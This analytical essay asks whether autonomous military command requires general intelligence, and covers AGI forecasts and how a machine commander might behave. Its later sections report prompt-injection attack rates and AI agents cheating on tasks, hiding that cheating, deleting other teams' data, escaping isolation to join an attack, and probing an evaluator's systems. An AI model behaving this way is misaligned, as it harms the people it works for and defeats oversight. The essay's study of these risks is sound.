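The two sides were largely answering different questions, and neither proposed letting a model decide the aims of a war. Amodei's point was about what the models can do, and the evidence supports it. Even the best models got some easy questions wrong in the Google test of consistency, and an enemy would look for such mistakes. Parnell was arguing about who has the authority to set limits, and a government can hold his view while agreeing that the models are unreliable.

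The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

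The government's argument also applies to the river fleet. If the drones relied on a company's model, the company's engineers could change how the drones behaved, or stop fixing them when the enemy found a new way to trick them. An army could reduce this dependence by running its own copy of the model, but it would need its own engineers to keep that copy up to date.

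## What does the claim imply about when autonomous command arrives?

If robust strategy needs general intelligence, no machine can run a campaign by itself before AGI exists. The forecast date for AGI is then also the earliest possible date for autonomous command. In 2013, that date was decades away. Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner, so the same premise allows for autonomous command within a few years, even though nothing learned about war explains the change.

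### The forecasts from 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts taken around the time of the LessWrong discussion. The median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050.

Two commenters in *Near-Term Risk* gave dates of their own. The one who said that nobody could yet program the choice of where to put a robot and its fuel guessed that robots would not be making strategic decisions for at least twenty years. The other, apparently the person who wrote that directing large groups of robots would almost certainly require AGI, made a series of forecasts about the US armed forces:

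| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No robot strategists | Until at least 2033 | Correct so far |
| Army deploys unmanned ground combat units "in serious numbers" | 2035, ± 5 years | Open |
| Most of the Air Force is unmanned | 2040, ± 5 years | Open |
| No human in the decision loop on one aircraft's flights | 2045, ± 5 years | Open |
| The same for a squadron, including maintenance and command | 2065, ± 5 years | Open |
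| The same for anything larger | Never | Open |

The commenter described the Air Force range as "50% bounds", meaning an even chance that the true date falls inside it, and presumably meant the same for the other three. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should therefore miss about two of the four. The commenter also thought the Air Force was more likely to be late than early.

The earliest of the four ranges begins in 2030, so until then these forecasts can fail only if something happens too soon, and nothing on the list clearly has. The guess about strategists has held for thirteen of its twenty years, since no AI is publicly known to have commanded a whole campaign. It deserves only modest credit, because few people in 2013 expected otherwise. The reasoning behind it was also partly out of date, because planning programs such as CADET could already schedule fuel and ammunition once a person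 had chosen the strategy.

Some of the forecasts will be hard to score even when their dates arrive. Another participant asked what "serious numbers" meant and got no answer. "In the loop" is even harder to pin down. Brookings' *In the loop armed robots and the future of war* argues that people have long been redefining the phrase as machines gain authority. It could describe an officer who approves every shot, one who can call the aircraft back, or one who chose the search area the day before. Some weapons that choose their own final target existed before the forecast, so on a loose reading the 2045 prediction could have been true already when the commenter made it.

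In January 2009 the defence analyst John Pike predicted in the Washington Post that robots would be killing on the battlefield within a decade. A reply on the law blog Opinio Juris, *John Pike on "Stone-Cold Robot Killers on the Battlefield"* (2009), called that date unimaginable for the robot snipers Pike had in mind. It predicted that robots would spend a long time in other jobs before they were used to fire weapons. The reply was right about the decade, as no army had replaced its snipers with autonomous robots by 2019. The order it predicted looks doubtful, though, because some of the first battlefield machines to gain much autonomy in Ukraine were attack drones.

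### When researchers expected the games to fall

Forecasts about strategy games are easier to check. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, each of which they put to a few dozen people chosen at random. Four of the milestones were as follows:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Result |
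|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 years (2019) | Not met by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (early 2020) | A program beat elite professionals in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 years (2022) | Nearly met in 2019 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years (early 2034) | Date still ahead |

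DeepMind's AlphaStar came close to the StarCraft milestone three years early, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes that it did not beat the very best players, which the milestone required. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) still lists both StarCraft II and Angry Birds as future milestones. Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, looks much less like war than StarCraft. According to *Atari early*, the website of a contest for Angry Birds programs cited the survey as pressure to do better.

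Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 milestones after six and a half years. The researchers had expected about nine to be met by then, and Levermore counted ten. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an event that occurs scores 0.3², or 0.09, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

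Levermore changed his mind about StarCraft within days. The revised version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* counts StarCraft as not met and gives the researchers a score of 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive sooner by the same factor (0.29). Their dates were therefore about right on average, though 0.21 is only a little better than the score for always answering 50%. But progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in writing text and code, which is where today's general-purpose models came from.

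The same researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, so they evidently didn't think StarCraft required general intelligence. Someone who did think so in 2016 would have expected the StarCraft milestone no earlier than AGI, around 2061, and would have been wrong by about four decades. When AGI seems far off, mistakenly believing that a task is AI-complete can therefore make a forecast decades too late. StarCraft is a closed domain, though, so this doesn't show that the belief is mistaken about war.

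The Go milestone may be more informative about war than the other three. It requires a machine to learn as much from each game as a person does. Grace and colleagues note that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. A commander has far fewer wars to learn from than Lee had games, and the researchers expected the Go milestone to take about three times as long to reach as the StarCraft one.

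### How soon people now expect AGI

A forecast of autonomous command that depends on AGI can't be more reliable than the forecast of AGI, and researchers' answers about AGI have depended heavily on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked the rest a logically similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, and those answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The survey's organisers, quoted by Levermore, also found that people asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but people asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

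Several prominent forecasts are now far shorter than any of these. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave new estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

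Only the second forecast bears on command, since a superhuman AI researcher might know no more about supplying a fleet than a human AI researcher does. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably be better than generals at their jobs, and it would go well beyond the usual definition of AGI.

The group had changed its view quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. The biggest reason for the later change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given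 a speed-up that large by November a less than 4% chance. They mostly conclude that the model was badly wrong, rather than that METR's estimate is too high. Several simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of its own research Anthropic has automated, also pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives similar dates. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has shortened his forecast to two or three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

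Hassabis has a commercial interest in AGI seeming close, but recent experience gives little reason to dismiss his forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months took between six and 18. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which is untested, Hassabis's two or three years would become two to nine, and AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035.

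These forecasts also use different standards. A machine might meet Hassabis's standard and still be too easy to fool to run a campaign. Even if strategy needs general intelligence, AGI and autonomous command would arrive together only if "AGI" includes the abilities an enemy would test. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Command is open-ended, so it could be among the last abilities to arrive.

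### How much the claim changes the forecast

There are two ways for autonomous command to arrive by a given year. AGI may arrive and turn out to be able to command, or a system without general intelligence may manage it while AGI is still missing. The total chance is the sum of the two:

*A* × *s* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *c*) × *n*

- *A* is the chance that AGI arrives by that year.
- *s* is the chance that AGI, if it has arrived, can command.
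- *c* is how strongly someone believes that robust strategy needs general intelligence, from 0 to 1.
- *n* is the chance that a system without general intelligence can command by that year, if AGI has not arrived and the claim is false.

If the claim is true, the second route is closed, which is why *n* counts only in proportion to 1 − *c*. Here are the results for 2035 with invented numbers. Both columns use *s* = 0.8 and *n* = 0.4, and differ only in how likely AGI is:

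| Belief in the claim (*c*) | AGI unlikely by 2035 (*A* = 0.1) | AGI likely by 2035 (*A* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 59% |
| 1 | 8% | 56% |

For example, someone who thinks AGI is likely and is undecided about the claim gets 56% (0.7 × 0.8) from the first route and 6% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4) from the second.

The claim matters most when AGI looks unlikely. In that case, a firm believer in the claim puts the chance of autonomous command at 8%, and someone who rejects it puts the chance at 44%. When AGI looks likely, the gap shrinks from 36 to 12 percentage points, because most of the chance comes through AGI whether or not there is another route. Whether strategy was AI-complete was therefore one of the most important questions in 2013 for anyone worried about robot armies. For people who accept today's shortest AGI forecasts,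 it matters less than whether those forecasts are right.

The believer's estimate also changes most with news about AGI. It rises sevenfold from the left column to the right, from 8% to 56%, while the estimate of someone who rejects the claim rises by only about half. A person who was reassured by the claim in 2013 but now expects AGI soon should be almost as worried as someone who never believed it.

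The formula treats *n* as fixed, but *n* probably rises with progress towards AGI. If the AI Futures Project is right, companies could have superhuman AI researchers before they have AI that can do everything. Those researchers might build much better war simulators and train a specialised strategist in them. The route without AGI also includes general-purpose models that fall short of AGI but have been heavily trained in command. If these possibilities are plausible, *n* should be higher in the right-hand column, which would make the claim matter more. With *n* = 0.8, for instance, the gap there would be 24 points instead of 12.

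The value of *s* needs as much justification as the others, because the claim doesn't imply that general intelligence is sufficient for command. Even someone who is certain of the claim gets 21% in the right-hand column if they think AGI would have only a 30% chance of commanding well by 2035, perhaps because it would have had no experience of a real war.

The claim also affects where to look for early signs. If it is true, autonomous command should not appear before AI can do most other cognitive work, so tests of general ability would give some warning. Otherwise, the first sign might be an unusually good military simulator, which an army would have good reason to keep secret.

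### Being able to command and being allowed to

All of these percentages concern what machines could do, while the dated forecasts from 2013 concern what the US armed forces will field, which depends on budgets, laws and generals' decisions as well as software. Grace and colleagues made the same distinction in their survey, which counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year "if they chose to".

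Autonomous command also requires an armed force to deploy the machine. Suppose that, if a machine can command by 2035, there is a one-in-four chance that some armed force has let one run a campaign by then. The 56% in the table becomes 14%, and the 68% becomes 17%. Disagreement about the chance of deployment can easily change the result more than disagreement about AI-completeness.

Kapoor and colleagues make the clearest case that adoption will be slow. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations adapt. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They also cite continuing public resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers. An army would face similar delays while it tested a machine commander, rewrote its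 doctrine and decided who would be responsible for the machine's mistakes.

The 2013 commenter reasoned similarly, placing a mostly unmanned Air Force roughly one generation of aircraft ahead because an air force that has just bought crewed fighters will keep flying them for decades. The commenter also thought that large robot armies would cost too much. At $6,000 a year each for maintenance, 100 million robots would use up the entire US military budget of the time, and the commenter expected the true figure to be about a thousand times higher. Another participant replied that technologies become less expensive over time, which has largely proved true of small attack drones in the war in Ukraine. An army that buys cheap drones by the thousand and soon loses them can change its equipment in months.

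Kapoor and colleagues write about society in general, but armies face more pressure to hand over decisions than hospitals do. A hospital can usually wait for better evidence without being displaced by one that didn't, while an army that refuses to hand over decisions may lose to one that has. This pressure is strongest during a long war, when armies also relax their rules for testing. The gap between ability and use could therefore be decades in peacetime and very short in a desperate war. In cyberattacks it could be shorter still, because an attacker can start using a new model without replacing any equipment.

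However, armies have their own reasons not to give machines command. Brookings reports the psychologist Robert Epstein's observation that a military will want a robot to learn and react, but won't want it to be too creative. A good strategist has to be creative, so the creativity a machine would need to command well also gives armies a reason not to let it command.

This may explain the strangest of the 2013 forecasts, that people would "never" leave the loop above the level of a squadron. Another participant asked what it meant, and the commenter doesn't seem to have answered. If the commenter thought that large-scale command required AGI, "never" could mean that AGI would never arrive. It makes more sense as a forecast that people would refuse to hand over that much authority, whatever machines could do. AGI's arrival would not refute that forecast, but would make it much harder to defend,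 because the Air Force would have to keep refusing every year. If there were a 5% chance each year that it agreed, the chance that it would still be refusing after thirty years would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

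## Would an AI able to command behave like a human commander?

Whether an air force should keep refusing depends partly on how a machine commander would behave. According to the 2013 argument, the first machine able to run a war by itself would be comparable to a human commander, but this comparison covers only ability. A separate argument is needed to show that a machine as capable as a general would also be about as cautious, and about as hard to trick or to order into a massacre, though people sometimes assume this.

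### The soldier who questions orders

In a 2017 post, Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued against campaigning for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He responded to the common objection that hackers could seize these weapons by saying that a machine "just as good at general reasoning as the humans it replaced" would not fall for a simple hack. If it could reason about military rules, its duties and its possible actions, it would probably be as suspicious of strange and apparently unlawful orders as human soldiers are.

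Suppose a river fleet receives a message with the right codes ordering it to sink a civilian ferry. A simple program would check the codes and attack. A machine that reasoned well could notice that the ferry carries no military supplies, that the commanding general ruled it out as a target the previous morning, and that she is on a flight and can't have sent the message.

General ability would therefore help a machine recognise a bad order, but the machine might still obey it, just as a lawyer who understands tax law very well might still help a client hide money from the tax office. The machine would refuse only if its training had also led it to put the law above the order.

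Human restraint also comes from rules and from dividing the work among several people, as Bogosian's account of artillery shows. Soldiers memorise their rules of engagement and don't deliberate over each death. An observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks that the shells won't hit civilians or friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. Bogosian used this to argue that killing by machine is no more impersonal than killing by an army, which seems fair. But dividing the work also means that an unlawful bombardment requires several people to take part, any of whom could object. A machine that replaced all of them would remove those chances to stop the bombardment.

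### The army that never mutinies

*Near-Term Risk* raises the opposite fear. It adds to Daniel Suarez's warning about lethal autonomy that drones, unlike soldiers, can't rebel. Even Hitler had to persuade people to follow him. In the paper's view, it is unthinkable that American soldiers would decide one evening to help a tyrant murder all opponents, but not at all unthinkable that the tyrant could do it with combat drones. A robot army might also grow faster, since a soldier takes 18 years to reach adulthood.

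One participant replied that soldiers have also tortured and raped people without being ordered to, and that a drone won't do that out of boredom. Another agreed but thought this mattered less when a tyrant was taking over his own country, because soldiers do such things to people they regard as the enemy. Bosnia, one of the wars they were discussing, gives reason to doubt this, since many of the killers and victims there had recently been fellow citizens.

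Bogosian and the author of the 2013 post had different machines in mind. Bogosian's could reason as broadly as a soldier, whereas the 2013 post was about "near-term tool AI". How well a machine reasons and whom it obeys can vary separately, as a president's order to attack parliament would show:

| | Training to obey any valid order | Training to refuse unlawful orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow tool** | Attacks, but needs people to supply and direct it | Refuses only in the cases its designers listed |
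| **General reasoner** | Understands that this is a coup and plans it well | Recognises the coup and refuses |

If planning for large robot forces needs general intelligence, as the 2013 commenter thought, a tyrant whose robots lack it still depends on officers and technicians, some of whom might refuse to help. A machine that could command would remove that protection, because the tyrant could do without most of them. The outcome would then depend on how the machine was trained and who controlled it.

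By 2019 Bogosian had accepted much of this worry, while still opposing campaigns against autonomous weapons. Bogosian wrote that a state could build AI to obey blindly and use it against rebellions that human soldiers would refuse to suppress. Soldiers who broke with their governments had recently helped revolutions in Sudan and Armenia. Bogosian thought control of the weapons in a domestic power struggle deserved more attention than accidents, and supported requiring autonomous weapons, for the time being, to refuse to target their own country's people. This requirement would be unnecessary if good reasoning were enough to make an AI refuse.

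*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, a post from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against some autonomous weapons, describes a dilemma in building weapons that can refuse orders. A weapon that can disobey its user may become uncontrollable, but one that can't removes an existing barrier to atrocities. Human armies face the same dilemma and handle it imperfectly, by requiring soldiers to obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones.

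The post also argues that it may be much simpler to make a weapon effective than lawful, and that making it lawful may be "AGI-complete". If so, armies could have machines that win battles long before they have machines that can tell which attacks the law allows. If strategy is just as hard, a machine commander would at least understand the law, but it would still need a reason to follow it when breaking it would help to win.

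### Planted instructions

Companies now use general-purpose models as agents that read emails, web pages and documents from strangers, and this partly tests Bogosian's claim about hacking. In an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this material, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. In the river war, this might be an instruction to the fleet's planner to leave the depot alone, planted in a captured supply list.

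*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it, so a supervisor who read only the reply would have had no warning.

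Even a 0.5% success rate is high against an enemy who can keep trying. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a hundred attempts give the enemy a 39% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give a 92% chance. A human officer who had rejected ninety forged orders would be on guard for the next one, but an agent that starts each task afresh won't remember the earlier attempts. But the attackers in the study knew more about each agent's task than a real enemy usually would, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

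Newer models have not solved the problem. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures, in which Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of indirect ones. OpenAI chose the attacks itself, so these figures don't show whether Sol is more or less secure than the models in the competition. If 2.87% of a real enemy's indirect attempts succeeded, about 24 attempts would give it an even chance of getting through at least once.

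The tests did not include people, who also fall for forgeries. But an officer who found the words "leave the depot alone" in a captured supply list would be very unlikely to mistake them for an order from headquarters. Current models sometimes make that kind of mistake even though they can explain fraud and forgery in detail, so Bogosian's claim is false of them.

Bogosian could answer that these models don't yet reason as well as the soldiers they would replace. The competition's organisers had also turned off step-by-step reasoning, the ability that matters most to the argument, in most of the models. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its reasoning and had the worst result. Across all 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability and resistance to attack. Better reasoning may help, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will be suspicious of a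 stranger's instructions.

### Agents that break the rules without an attacker

A commander can also misbehave without outside interference, for example by claiming a false success or by meeting a target in a way that harms their own side. AI agents do similar things. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A fleet's AI planner might similarly meet its fuel target by emptying another unit's depot.

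The rates differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

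Small differences in this table mean little, because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

Some of the strongest models available behaved best in the table, and Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5. Greater capability could explain this, but so could newer training methods, and the table can't separate the two. Behavior also differs greatly between developers, even though all the models in the table can do a wide range of cognitive work.

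Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a trend more directly in its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did so neither more nor less often. AISI concludes that the details of training substantially shape this behaviour. When Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common in newer models, and it similarly suspects that changes to their training are the reason.

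Some of AISI's cases show that a machine won't always refuse to do what it recognises as wrong. Models sometimes considered in writing whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. We would hope that an officer given an impossible order would report that it was impossible. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model was instead so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's own systems from the open internet and set off a security alert.

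Restraint also seems to consist of several qualities that need not go together. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting planted instructions, although they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An army that picked the most honest model might not get the one that was hardest to hijack. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models that reasoned skilfully about their opponents never backed down, another kind of recklessness that a test for cheating would not detect.

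A low rate of cheating in tests is also less reassuring than it seems. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that cheating has become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable. Developers can penalise the cheating they detect during training, but this may teach a model to cheat in ways they can't detect. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the company later found. Weapons may undergo the strictest safety testing of any machines, as Bogosian expected, but this helps only if the tests show how the weapons will behave in war.

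### What "human-level" leaves out

Even if developers solved these problems and built a machine commander with the judgement and restraint of a good human general, it would differ from a human in ways that affect how safe it is to put in charge.

An AI commander would be much faster than a human one. A general who made 20 important decisions a day and escalated a conflict unnecessarily once in every thousand would make that mistake every 50 days. A machine with the same error rate that made 2,000 decisions a day would make it twice a day. Slower decisions also give people time to telephone the other side or change their minds overnight.

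Bogosian granted that machines would let violence start and spread more quickly, but thought the conflicts would be easier to settle, since a country can accept money for lost equipment in a way that it can't for dead soldiers. This is plausible for a skirmish between drones at sea, but less so when machines command whole campaigns, which would affect cities as well as drones. The Future of Life Institute describes a further difficulty in a post about what happens when both sides have autonomous weapons. Each army wants its machines to be predictable to their users, but a predictable machine is easy for an enemy to exploit. The institute expects this to result in clashes that nobody can predict and that move too fast for people to stop.

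It takes decades to produce a good general, but an army could also copy a good machine commander to every front within hours. Copying would change how likely an army is to refuse an unlawful order. If the order has to pass through ten officers, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Ten identical copies of a machine with the same 20% chance would probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance that at least one refuses would stay close to 20%. Real officers influence each other, so 89% is too high, but they still differ more than copies do.

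If the machine refused reliably, a tyrant would face an army united in refusal and could not promote a more willing officer in the machine's place. But the tyrant might retrain the machine, which nobody can do to a general overnight.

An army also cannot assume that its machines will stop each other from misbehaving. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate when they should have been isolated from one another, and that 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

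A machine's memory could make it easier to hold to account. A participant in the 2013 discussion pointed out that an army can record a drone's orders and the main steps of its decisions, and keep the records indefinitely. These records would be more complete than most officers' memories. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it afterwards, so investigators would need to record what the machine did as well as the reasons it gave. The machine's owner could also restore it to an earlier state, deleting its memory of an illegal order that would have made a human general wary of the next one.

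### Is strategic skill the threshold to watch?

A machine's skills may also be much more uneven than a general's. It could schedule fuel better than any human but be worse than a lieutenant at noticing that an ally is frightened. "Human-level" is therefore a poor description of what to watch for. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on LessWrong, proposes watching instead for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of people at taking strategic action in the real world.

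The post associates this ability with leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen. At present it includes at least:

- modelling and predicting the world, especially people and groups
- persuading, manipulating, delegating and forming coalitions
- planning and gathering resources over years, and changing the plan as events require.

The post claims that AI agents will not pose a risk to humanity's survival until they reach the human level in tactics and strategy, but probably will soon afterwards. Before they reach that level, people would have to give them goals compatible with human interests or find reliable ways to limit what they can do.

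This threshold doesn't require AGI, by most definitions. An agent that was bad at solving a Rubik's Cube by hand could pay or persuade someone to solve one. That is also an objection to the claim that strategy needs general intelligence. An AI commanding a fleet might hire interpreters if it couldn't understand the local language, as human commanders do. It would need people's labour, so it wouldn't be independent of them in the 2013 argument's strict sense. But its employees wouldn't necessarily control it, any more than a general's interpreter controls the general, and some of them might not know whom they worked for.

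The post concedes that strategic skill "isn't a single capability", so AI may acquire its parts at different times. Models have already deceived one another effectively in Diplomacy while remaining poor at managing a shop. An agent might become a superb persuader years before it could carry out a long plan, with no clear moment when it became capable of strategy. It could also do serious harm through persuasion before it gained any of the other abilities on the list.

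One commenter objected that people will also use AI, so the best human groups will keep improving and AI agents might never overtake them. The post's author agreed that this was possible but expected agents to be able to copy most of the improvements. Another commenter thought the first agents good at strategy would have only a limited advantage over people with other AI tools, and that an agent on a laptop with little money would not be dangerous. The author replied that strategic action depends on circumstances, so an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups.

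That reply answers the objection but makes the threshold less useful as a warning. If an agent qualifies only once it has enough resources to outdo everyone else, people may discover that it has crossed the threshold too late to do much about it. It would be more useful to measure the component skills separately and track which agents have access to money, weapons and people.

An army would give a machine commander drones, fuel, codes and the authority to give orders on its first day, and could run a thousand copies of it around the clock. Even if the machine were no better at strategy than one competent officer, it might then outperform any human staff, so the army would need good evidence of the machine's loyalty and restraint well before it looked superhuman.
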